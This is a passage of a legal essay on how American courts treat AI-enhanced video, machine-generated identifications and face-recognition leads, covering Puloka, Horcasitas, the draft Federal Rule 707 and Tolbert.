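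On 29 March 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington uses the *Frye* test of general acceptance, so the outcome depended heavily on which field's acceptance counted. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* points out that film-makers use Topaz widely, but the judge held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, whose members had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

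The choice of field makes sense because a convincing but false detail is acceptable in a film. But it also allows a small profession to keep a new method out of court just by not testing it.

The judge also relied on two of Washington's rules of evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The judge found the video inadmissible under Rule 702, the state's counterpart of the federal rule on experts, and under Rule 403, because the danger of confusion substantially outweighed the video's probative value. The judge said the video used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown" and expected a time-consuming "trial within a trial" about the program. These rulings could persuade judges in states that have abandoned *Frye*.

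Jurors saw only the original video. They convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June.

The judge in *Puloka* objected that nobody could explain the program and that forensic analysts had not tested it, and so did not have to decide which objection mattered more. The defence offered no validation, though it could have filmed people holding phones, keys and guns with the same model of iPhone, at the same distance and in similar light, then run the footage through Topaz and counted how often one object turned into another. The decision leaves open what a court should do with an enhancement program that passes such a test but that nobody can explain.

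### Later rulings and current guidance

As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published American decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence, and no appeal court had reversed *Puloka*. *Puloka* is a trial judge's ruling, so it does not bind other courts. Newman (2024) reports in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expect that courts may eventually accept similar technology.

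Forensic guidance on AI enhancement is cautious and fairly limited. SWGDE says little about machine-learning methods of enlargement beyond advising analysts to be careful, because it can be hard to identify what the program did and repeat it. SWGDE's *Current Documents* still listed that guidance in summer 2026 and had no title devoted to AI enhancement. Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* argues that the field can no longer exclude AI altogether, since most recent advances in enhancement depend on it, but that its use needs tight limits.

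The most specific advice is about faces. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that a more attractive picture is not necessarily more useful for face recognition. In one example, a search with an original CCTV image returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After generative sharpening, the search did not return it. The program had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. An enhanced image can also produce a high score for a stranger. The model's training pictures can affect the apparent age or race of the person shown.

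NIST does not forbid police to search with a generated face, but any decision about a possible match must be based on a comparison with the original image. If a search with the sharpened face from the alley finds a man who looks just like it, the resemblance is not evidence that the program reproduced the burglar's face accurately.

### Video synopsis

A compiled video can mislead even if the footage of each person in it is genuine. Video synopsis condenses hours of footage into minutes, and BriefCam is a well-known commercial version. The software builds a picture of the empty scene, then detects and tracks each moving person or vehicle and cuts it out of the frames. It shifts these clips in time so that many from different times can play at once with little overlap, and pastes them onto the empty scene. Each figure usually has a small label showing its original time.

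Suppose 45 people cross camera 7's view during the six hours, one at a time, each taking 12 seconds. That is nine minutes of movement. If the synopsis shows nine people at a time, it lasts one minute, and the street looks busy throughout.

The synopsis is very useful for a detective looking for a grey rucksack, but a juror may draw false conclusions from it. A man who passed at 01:10 may appear to walk beside the burglar, who ran off at 02:04, as if they were accomplices. A woman who went home at midnight may look as if she must have seen the burglar's face. The program may also show a later passer-by before an earlier one if that fits better. Viewers can correct these impressions only if they read nine time labels at once. And if the detector missed someone, the synopsis may show bare pavement where that person stood.

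### The tracking chronology in People v. Tran

An ordinary compilation keeps events in order, and a California appeals court approved one in *People v. Tran* (2020). *Video-tracking evidence is admissible in California* (Marcus, 2022) describes the case. During a night-time brawl in San Diego, someone slammed a man head-first onto the pavement and paralysed him. Fredericks, who later testified in *Puloka*, synchronised five videos from nearby hotels, restaurants and a bystander's phone and put the events in sequence. He followed individuals from one video to another by details such as clothing patterns and the position of their feet.

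Fredericks marked each person he could follow with a coloured arrow. Tran's was blue, and it appeared in frames that showed him repeatedly punching the injured man. Fredericks told the jury that an arrow marked someone who was, in his opinion, the same person. Where an arrow was missing, the person might still have been present, but Fredericks could not prove it. He gave no opinion on who had thrown the victim to the ground.

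The trial judge found the participants "impossible" to track without Fredericks's help. The appeals court agreed that the evidence was admissible and compared the work to charts or diagrams. It saw no need for California's version of the *Frye* test, because Fredericks had used common sense and long-standing tools and had changed the underlying videos only to improve their quality and correct their proportions. The court also held that Tran had waived the *Frye* point, so its remarks on it carry less weight than a ruling on a fully argued challenge.

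The comparison with a chart seems too generous, because each arrow was an expert's opinion about identity. Fredericks said that several hundred certified analysts and technicians use the same procedures, but that does not show how often such arrows mark the wrong man. Still, the defence could stop the video at any arrow and ask Fredericks why he had put it there.

*Tran* supports showing the six clips in order, with their true times. It gives little support to the coloured box in the burglary film, because there may be nobody to question about the box, and matching by embeddings is neither common sense nor a long-standing tool. It gives even less support to a synopsis, because the exhibit in *Tran* was meant to establish what happened at the same moment.

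### What should accompany a compiled exhibit

Federal Rule 1006, which covers summaries of recordings too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, already requires the party offering one to make the originals or duplicates available to the other side. For a compiled video, the originals are necessary but not enough, because the defence may not have time to watch 240 hours. The exhibit should come with:

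- the complete original recordings, in their native format where possible, and an unmarked copy of every clip used;
- the camera and source time for each clip, or for each figure in a synopsis, with the clock correction applied;
- an account of the omissions, covering the gaps between clips, the cameras and hours left out, and anyone whom the software detected but the editor dropped;
- a statement of whether a person or a program placed each mark, and by what criterion.

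The times should also be visible on the screen. If the clip from camera 7 ends at 02:04:10 and the next begins on camera 12 at 02:05:30, jurors who see no times may think the man covered the distance instantly. For enlarged pictures, SWGDE advises analysts to have the unprocessed and processed versions available in court and to be ready to explain both. Analysts need to do the same for an enhanced clip in a compilation.

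### The generated victim in Arizona

On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated a prison sentence because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead victim. The video played no part in proving guilt, since the victim's family made it after the verdict and no jury saw it. The court upheld the conviction.

A jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother read words she had written, saying that he believed in forgiveness. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the likeness began by explaining that AI had recreated him. "I loved that AI," the judge said, and called the forgiveness genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence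 of ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

Horcasitas had not objected at the time, so he had to show fundamental error on appeal. The state argued the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The video also matched something he had written, which another brother read out in court.

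The appeals court replied that the video presented a sister's imaginings as the victim's own voice and held that "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026) notes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the genuine footage embedded in the video was permissible.

The court could not establish exactly how the video had affected the sentence, and a plea for forgiveness would not be expected to lead to a maximum term. But the court was sure that the video had played a role, and found that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. It objected that Pelkey had never said the words in the video, so a better explanation of the software, or proof that it reproduced faces and voices accurately, would not have answered the objection. Wales has said she is prepared to read the words herself at the new hearing.

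## American reliability rules for machine output

In the burglary case, the prosecution wants the jury to accept the software's identification of the figure on camera 7 as the man who unlocks his front door on camera 31, whereas Stacey Wales never claimed that her brother had spoken the words in the video. American law's main safeguard against unreliable claims like the prosecution's is Rule 702, which requires reliable methods, reliably applied. But Rule 702 governs witnesses who testify as experts, and the prosecution may not need an expert.

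### An officer who only ran the program

If the prosecution calls a forensic video analyst who used the tool and concluded that the two figures are the same man, the defence can challenge that opinion before the jury hears it. The analyst must then show that the tool's method works, including on dark footage like this. If the analyst cannot, the judge should exclude the opinion.

The prosecution could instead call the detective, who selected the figure on camera 7, clicked "search", and saw a match with a score of 0.93. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, so the detective cannot tell the jury what 0.93 means. But the prosecution can argue that the detective is only reporting what the screen displayed, not giving an opinion. Furman writes that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" here, and gives the example of a face recognition result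 presented by a witness who only pressed the button. The prosecution might even offer a printout with a written certificate under Rule 902(13) instead of calling a witness.

The law may therefore set the lowest requirements for the witness who knows the least about the tool. Cross-examination does not make up for this, because the detective can truthfully answer "I don't know" to every question about the tool. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

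A judge who sees the problem might still decide that the detective is relaying an expert's opinion and apply Rule 702, or exclude the match under Rule 403 because it would mislead the jury, but nothing in the rules clearly requires either.

### Red-light cameras and hearsay

A hearsay objection to the detective repeating a machine's output usually fails, because hearsay rules cover only statements by people. The leading state case is the California Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *People v. Goldsmith*.

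An automatic camera in Inglewood photographed Carmen Goldsmith's car at a red light. The evidence was photographs and a twelve-second video, with the date, time, place and how long the light had been red printed on the images. No witness had seen the offence. A police investigator explained how the system worked, but Goldsmith argued that the prosecution needed a witness from Redflex, the private company that ran and maintained it.

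The court disagreed. It held that the images and printed data were not hearsay, because California's Evidence Code defines a statement as something a person makes. The investigator's testimony was enough to authenticate them, with the help of a statutory presumption that a printout accurately represents the stored image or data. The court also refused to require testimony about the accuracy and maintenance of the hardware and software as a condition of admission. The defence could raise possible errors in cross-examination.

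This works fairly well for a red-light camera. Anyone can see in the photograph where the car is and what colour the light is, and an engineer can say exactly how the timer measures the seconds. Nobody can check the inferred link between cameras 7 and 31 in this way. Yet the reasoning in *Goldsmith* does not distinguish the two, because no person produced the 0.93 either. A court that followed *Goldsmith* closely, and did not think of the match as expert evidence, could admit the match through an officer with a general idea of how the product works.

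The federal appeals court for the western states reached a similar result in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested a man who said he was still in Mexico at the time. The prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a marker and map coordinates on the American side. The court said the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, but that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be. It left the risk of machine error to the rules on authentication, which set a much lower standard than Rule 702.

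Under that distinction, if an analyst draws the coloured box around the man in the burglary film and does not testify, the defence can object that the box is hearsay. The defence cannot make that objection if software draws the box, even though it is no better able to question the software than to question the absent analyst.

### The rule published in August 2025

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered amending Rule 702 to close the gap but decided against it because the rule had just been amended in 2023 and applies to experts of every kind. On 2 May 2025 the committee voted to seek comments on a separate Rule 707, as Furman reported that month, and the judiciary published the draft in August.

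The published text covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit this evidence only if it satisfied the four requirements of Rule 702. The text exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

Under this text, the prosecution could no longer avoid the reliability test by calling the detective. It would have to persuade the judge that the match met all four requirements. But the text did not specify who had to supply the proof, so a supplier's test report might have been enough.

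The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives a total of more than 70, which presumably includes late comments. In *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the legal news service Law360 considered Rule 707 the most prominent of about a dozen federal rule proposals out for comment that year.

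Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) looked at how other laws define machinery and pointed out that court rules already treat faxes and emails as electronic transmissions. It read the reference to Rule 702 as limiting the draft to something like opinion, and guessed that the committee had in mind a non-expert who feeds economic data into a program and asks what the data mean for consumers. Other commenters found "simple scientific instruments" vague.

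A more fundamental objection was that Rule 707 might encourage the practice it was meant to control, because a party that had assumed it needed an expert could read the rule as permission to do without one. Other critics wanted AI evidence to have its own tests. One witness, whose testimony appears in the January hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), argued that the rule should be independent of Rule 702. The law firm BLB&G (2026) warned that a rule too similar to existing ones might miss problems specific to AI. The committee answered that separate tests would hold the same output to one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

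The Justice Department opposed Rule 707. According to the law firm Proskauer, the department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said it would rather have no Rule 707. She said judges could demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She also worried about the many established technologies that combine AI with other software.

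The department's two arguments do not fit together well. If Rule 702 already covers a match introduced through a detective, a new rule confirming this would add very little to prosecutors' burden. The concern about established technologies is stronger, because a broad definition could force the government to prove the reliability of ordinary software repeatedly.

The federal defenders, who represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, took the opposite view. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI output in their cases without an expert. She gave the example of Cellebrite, which police use to copy the contents of phones. She said a plain copy may need no expert, but if police then run the copy through an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, the result is an opinion, and a court should be able to require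 an expert foundation for it. The same distinction applies between exporting the video from camera 7 and using software to identify the people in it.

### The May 2026 redraft

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three alternatives. One required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable. Another required an expert both for that purpose and at trial, so that the defence could cross-examine someone. This would have made Rule 707 do little more than restate Rule 702. Members preferred a middle version, which Furman sets out in full.

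Clause (a) restates the four requirements of Rule 702 instead of cross-referring to them. It covers evidence that "is a product of artificial intelligence", a phrase that replaces "machine-generated". As before, it applies only when a party offers the evidence at trial without an expert, and only when the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if it came from a witness. The thirty flags that led the detective to six recordings would fall outside it, because the prosecution does not offer them as proof. So would a video like the one in *Puloka*, because the defence presented that video through an expert.

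The main change is in clause (b), which ordinarily requires the party offering the output to "provide an expert" who can explain why the AI system's way of producing it was reliable. In exceptional circumstances, the court may rely on other proof that the data, the methods and their application were good enough. The draft's explanatory note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule from the start, took "provide" to mean that the expert need not always testify in person, since experts already give evidence by affidavit in some admissibility hearings. If so, an expert could satisfy the judge and the jury could still hear about the match only from the detective.

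Once the match is in evidence, the defence can challenge it with reports, data and its own expert, or show that the tool has produced inconsistent results, but it cannot cross-examine the tool. The note therefore suggests that the judge consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Clause (c) makes notice a condition of admission. The other side must learn of the evidence early enough to have a fair opportunity to meet it, but the clause does not specify a number of days. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be needed.

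Clause (d) replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts of which a court can take judicial notice, meaning facts so clearly established that nobody has to prove them. Capra's example was a distance on Google Maps. The exemption would not cover a match between two hooded figures. Shapiro called judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technologies, while Roth expected courts to agree, after a period of transition, on which technologies qualify.

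Clause (e) borrows a definition from a 2020 Act of Congress, under which artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition covers the re-identification tool, which predicts that two figures are the same man. It arguably also covers a red-light camera that decides when to take a photograph, because it doesn't require a system to learn from examples. It seems less precise than the committee hoped when it dropped the term "machine-generated", and it differs from the definition the Justice Department uses.

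### The draft note and a match between two cameras

The note lists what a judge will usually have to consider. Here is how each point might apply to the match.

| What the judge considers | The link between cameras 7 and 31 |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the population in the case well enough | Pictures of students on a sunny campus would be poor support. The prosecution would want night scenes, hoods and winter coats, and people who resemble the defendant |
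| Whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances | A high benchmark score would not show this. A test on known pairs, filmed at night by cameras like these, might |
| What records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output | If the supplier has replaced the model since the search and kept no copy, nobody can repeat the match |
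| Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the other side can get access to it | NIST's face tests would not count, because this tool compares clothing and build. A licence that forbids outside testing would weaken the prosecution's case |
| Whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the process works | An account of embeddings and thresholds explains how. Why this pair scored 0.93 is much harder to say |

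Under the note's most important passage, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should "in most cases" find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. That party may overcome the problem by showing through an expert how the machine was trained and by establishing, for instance with validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) had proposed nearly the same sentence in December, without the words "through an expert".

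The draft falls between the two camps described earlier. Courts would presume that they need an explanation, but proof of accuracy could rebut that presumption. In practice, this is closer to the position of Morrison and colleagues than it appears, because almost every tool that matches people in video relies on a neural network whose individual results nobody can fully explain. Most cases would therefore depend on proof of accuracy.

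The note also misdescribes why some systems are hard to explain. It says that nobody can explain them because "the machine has developed the ability to program itself". Most video tools do not program themselves. Their developers train them and fix the parameters before release, and the results are hard to explain because they depend on millions of parameters at once. A supplier could argue that the presumption does not apply to its tool because the tool has not changed since release. The committee could avoid that argument by referring to systems whose results nobody can explain.

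The note also does not define a low error rate. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the tool on 500 pairs of different people, filmed at night by similar cameras, and gets no false matches. This result would not show that the tool is close to perfect, because a tool with an actual false match rate of 0.6 percent would produce it about one time in twenty.

Whether a false match rate of 0.6 percent is low depends on how the detective found the man. If he was already the only suspect and the tool made a single comparison, an innocent man would have about a 1 in 170 chance of matching, provided he looked no more like the burglar than the people in the test did. If the tool found him by searching 20,000 tracks, the same rate would produce about 120 false matches. A judge can ask about this under the requirement that the method be reliably applied to the facts of the case, but the note would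 be more useful if it told judges to ask how many comparisons the tool had made.

On these facts, the detective's testimony alone should fail under the redraft. Expert testimony based on the laboratory's results might succeed if there had been only one comparison, but probably should fail if there had been 20,000.

### What happened in October 2026

In May, the committee agreed that the changes were large enough to require a new round of comment, but decided to consult technical experts and practising lawyers about both Rule 707 and Rule 901(c), the draft on deepfakes, before sending the redraft out. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the October symposium as a chance to decide whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. According to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*,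 the committee was to meet in Boston on 15 October.

The symposium does not seem to have saved the project. Bellin wrote in an abstract posted that day that the federal proposal had not survived public comment. A day later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) still described judges as considering changes to the evidence rules. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the effort, amid disputes over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI.

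The committee's formal decision in Boston remains unclear. Bellin's description fits the August 2025 text better than the redraft the committee had already replaced it with. No version of Rule 707 is in force. The Standing Committee, which must approve a draft before the judiciary publishes it, next meets on 5 January 2027.

Even if revived, the proposed rule would be years from taking effect. At the May meeting, Furman said that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. Each summer that passes without publication adds a year, so Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away.

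### Whether to wait

The best argument for waiting is that hardly anyone can point to a case the rule would govern. The witness who wanted a rule independent of Rule 702 searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Above the Law, a legal news site, called the rule's subject "a problem that’s not a problem" and noted that plaintiffs' and corporate lawyers, who seldom agree, had both objected at the hearing. A definition of AI written now may also be outdated by the time the rule takes effect. Meanwhile, judges can use their existing powers, as the judge in *Puloka* did. If real cases appear, the committee can draft a rule based on their facts.

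But searching published opinions is a poor way to find this problem. More than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and trial judges decide most objections without a written opinion. Defence lawyers may not object if they know that the hearsay rule does not apply and that Rule 702 might not. The search was also for generative AI, and tools that match faces or clothing are usually not generative.

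The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in a February 2026 letter, explaining that AI output often works like expert testimony and that without the rule a party could use it to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts. Roth told the committee that a judge today could admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, and called that untenable.

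For criminal trials, the case for adopting the rule seems stronger. If the problem is as rare as the Justice Department believes, judges will seldom need the rule and it will do little harm. If the defenders are right, every year of delay leaves some defendants facing machine output that nobody has had to prove reliable. The definition is the weak point, since a loose one could cause the needless litigation that the department fears. Redrafting clause (e) could address this without abandoning the rest of the rule.

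### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Bellin, who teaches at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence. Experts must already show that the AI tools they use are reliable, and courts can deter and detect forgeries. For AI evidence that those rules don't adequately address, Bellin draws on hearsay law instead of the expert rules in an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*. A court would treat an AI system's statement much as it treats a statement by an absent person.

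The federal committee regards hearsay rules as a poor fit for machine output. Furman explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is an odd reason to admit the output, since the lack of cross-examination is the main reason for excluding hearsay.

The proposal has the immediate advantage of letting the court deal with the match without a hearing on the design of neural networks. If the detective began to say that the system linked the two men, the defence lawyer would object that this was hearsay, and the judge would stop the detective. The prosecution would then have to find an exception or do without the match.

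The usual hearsay exceptions would not help much. The business records exception does not generally cover material prepared for a trial. The residual exception, Rule 807, is more promising. It requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which might include good validation, and the statement must be more probative than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. The prosecution would have trouble meeting the second condition if it could have called an analyst instead.

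It could also call that analyst. Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so, and the court would then test the opinion under Rule 702. So the hearsay route leads to nearly the same result as the redraft, with an expert testifying, but it uses an objection that every trial lawyer knows.

It also has gaps. The prosecution might say that the detective mentions the match only to explain why the police went to that house, not to prove that the match is correct. Judges sometimes accept this reason for admitting anonymous tips. The jury would still hear that the system had matched the defendant, and Rule 707 might not prevent this either, unless the judge ruled that the match was really being used as proof.

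The bar would also apply to the defence. If the tool had linked the burglar to a different man with a score of 0.95, the defendant would need an exception or an expert before the jury could hear about that result. The redraft creates a similar burden, which falls hardest on defendants who cannot pay for an expert.

Hearsay law would also need a limit on which machines can make a statement. If every machine can, the clock in a red-light camera can too, and *Goldsmith* would have to be decided differently. If only AI can, the rule needs a definition of AI, and the federal committee has not agreed on one after more than a year of trying.

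### State rules

According to Bellin, the states have been unable to agree either. Courts in each state can still apply their own version of *Frye* or *Daubert* to an expert who uses AI, but the specific laws some states have passed cover only parts of the problem.

Louisiana acted first on AI evidence in general. A 2025 law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. They violate the law if they offer false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing the problem, when they knew or should have known of it. These rules are in the state's Code of Civil Procedure, so they do not govern the burglary trial. They also concern fakes, so they would not cover an honest but wrong match.

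New York's clearest ruling on AI-generated evidence comes from a civil case, *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages, but could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it had used. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. In a decision that does not bind other courts, the judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should undergo a *Frye* hearing.

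A bill introduced in the New York legislature in 2023 would have gone further in criminal cases. It distinguished evidence that AI *creates*, by producing new information, from evidence that it *processes*, by drawing a conclusion from existing information. The party offering either kind would have had to establish that the specific use of AI was reliable and accurate. Created evidence would also have needed substantial support from other admissible evidence. The sharpened face from the alley looks like created evidence, so it would have needed that support, unlike the link between the two cameras, which looks like processed evidence.

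The most demanding state laws deal with face recognition. Under a 2022 Virginia law, police may use only systems that found at least 98 percent of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Police cannot rely on a match in a warrant application, but a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. Virginia's legislature took the rare step of accepting measured accuracy without requiring the software's results to be explained, though the threshold covers only how often the software finds the right person, not how often it picks the wrong one. A 2024 Maryland law bars face recognition results from trial but lets prosecutors use them to support a warrant or at a preliminary hearing if they also have independent evidence.

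Neither law would stop the jury from hearing about the link between cameras 7 and 31. Both define the technology by its analysis of faces, but the software in the burglary case compared a rucksack, a jacket and a man's build.

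## Disclosure and the defence's means of testing the system

The American rules on reliability and hearsay apply only when someone offers a machine's output as evidence. If the police use the output only to find a suspect, the prosecution can leave it out of the trial, and no judge has to examine whether the software works. The defence may not know that the police used the software.

### When the software supplies only a lead

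Suppose the detective in the burglary case runs a face search on a still from the alley camera. The search returns twenty faces. The detective puts the seventh into an array of six photographs, and the passer-by picks him out. At trial the passer-by identifies the defendant, and the prosecution mentions neither the search nor a score, so even the notice requirement in draft Rule 707 would not apply. But the identification is weaker than it looks, because a search for similar faces tends to find people who resemble the burglar. Even if the defendant is innocent, a witness could easily mistake him for the burglar.

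Defendants often do not learn of face recognition searches. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with three other groups, cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 face recognition cases from police in fifteen states. The newspaper found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

Suppliers' terms can encourage this. Clearview AI, which searches more than 70 billion images taken from the internet, is a major supplier in the Cleveland area. The reports detectives there receive carry a disclaimer that the results are only leads, are for internal use and should not go outside the agency. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reports that a regional centre ran 975 searches in about six months for some 158 police departments, and that one suburb's query in a shoplifting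 case generated 284 leads. A police report that names only one of those leads gives a very different impression of the search.

A judge can still examine a lead if the defence finds out about it. In *State v. Archambault*, a 2024 Minnesota burglary case, an analyst used a program called FaceVACS to search for matches to a still of a man carrying a television out of a clinic. The program returned twenty booking photographs, and she chose Gerald Archambault's by eye. The judge held that neither the program nor the process reliably produced accurate results and suppressed the match under Minnesota's version of *Frye*. The case continued because an independent tip had also named Archambault.

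Some innocent people learn of the face recognition search only after their arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky man whom police jailed for check fraud after a face match, although he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, though a civil suit comes too late to help anyone defend a criminal charge. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion.

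### State v. Tolbert

*State v. Tolbert* is the best-documented American dispute over an undisclosed lead, and its facts come mainly from Judge Calabrese (2025). On 14 February 2024, Cleveland street cameras filmed a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man twice from behind. The victim walked away, and paramedics found him dead in his bathtub the next day. The footage showed the gunman near an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street before and after the shooting.

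On 20 February, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building and enter a convenience store. They sent stills from the store's video to the regional fusion centre, which shares intelligence among police agencies. The centre ran a Clearview search and reported Qeyeon Tolbert as a "likely match". According to the ACLU, the search had returned at least eight candidate photographs, not all of the same person.

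That day, a detective applied for a warrant to search Apartment 1 at the same address. He swore that through the fusion centre the police had "received an identification" of the suspect, who was on parole to that apartment. He did not mention face recognition, Clearview, the other candidates or the disclaimer. A judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. A grand jury indicted Tolbert for aggravated murder and other crimes.

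The prosecution disclosed the Clearview report to the defence before trial, so Tolbert's lawyers could challenge the warrant. They also asked for a *Daubert* hearing on the technology. The trial court did not hold one because the prosecution said it would not use the face search at trial.

The court instead held a *Franks* hearing, named after the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*. To get one, a defendant must first make a substantial showing that the police knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in the warrant application, and that the warrant depended on it. If the defendant then proves this, the judge sets the statement aside and decides whether the rest of the application still justified the search. Misleading omissions can count as false statements.

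On 9 January 2025, the trial judge suppressed all the evidence from the apartment. He compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant and said that a source which admitted it was unreliable would have raised a red flag. He did not find that the detective had lied or been reckless, or decide whether the rest of the application was enough, so the appeals court reversed the order on 25 September 2025 and sent the case back for findings. It did not decide whether police must tell a judge that a lead came from face recognition.

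The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and the prosecution appealed again. Hoodline described the second appeal as pending on 5 June 2026, and no decision seems to have followed by early December. For now, the prosecution cannot use the pistol or the tracksuit.

One of the trial court's grounds looks weak. The ACLU reports that the court treated the warrant application as a court filing that required admissible evidence, and that Clearview had stated in a disclaimer that its results were not admissible. But judges routinely issue warrants on hearsay, and a supplier's disclaimer cannot change what they may consider. The ACLU does not rely on this ground. It mainly argues that the detective presented a tentative lead as a positive identification, and that nothing else in the application connected the suspect to Apartment 1 in a building with several apartments. The prosecution answers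 that the door the suspect used leads only to that apartment, but the application did not mention this.

A candid warrant application might well have succeeded. If a search of billions of images picks out a man whose parole address is the building the police are already watching, the address strongly corroborates the match, although Tolbert disputes that the records gave that address. Under Ohio law, whether a candid application would have succeeded may be irrelevant. *State v. Castagnola* (Ohio Supreme Court, 2015) requires a court to suppress the evidence if an officer deliberately, or with conscious indifference, presented a significant inference as fact. If the officer was only negligent, the court instead adds the missing facts and asks whether they would have justified the warrant.

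Clearview's face search compared Tolbert only with the man in the store. Detectives linked that man to the gunman through their own comparison of build, hair, clothing and walk, so testing Clearview could not confirm that link.

### Accurate records from an unlawful search

The defence can also argue that the police needed a warrant and had none. On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, excluded evidence from Flock, a company whose networked cameras photograph number plates and log where each car has been. *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* (Koebler, 2026) includes body-camera footage of a deputy scrolling through thirty days of a rental car's movements while he questions its driver, Melisa Kyle. The deputy then searched the car and found more than 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

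Hill held that the search of the records was unconstitutional and excluded the drugs too. Kyle could make that argument only because she knew about the search. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) explains that Hill relied on *Chatrie v. United States*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision on phone location data. She did not base her ruling on any error in the cameras. Most earlier courts had allowed such searches without a warrant, and Hill's ruling does not bind other judges. A federal appeals court now has a similar case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which the ACLU of Ohio (2026) filed a brief in November.

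### Favourable evidence, discovery and confrontation

Defendants have three other main ways to learn about or challenge software. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the defence, including evidence that only the police hold, if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the outcome. In the burglary case, that could include the six faces that ranked above the defendant's. The New Jersey Public Defender's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender* (2025) argues that information about a face search is favourable because it can show that the investigation was careless or point to another culprit.

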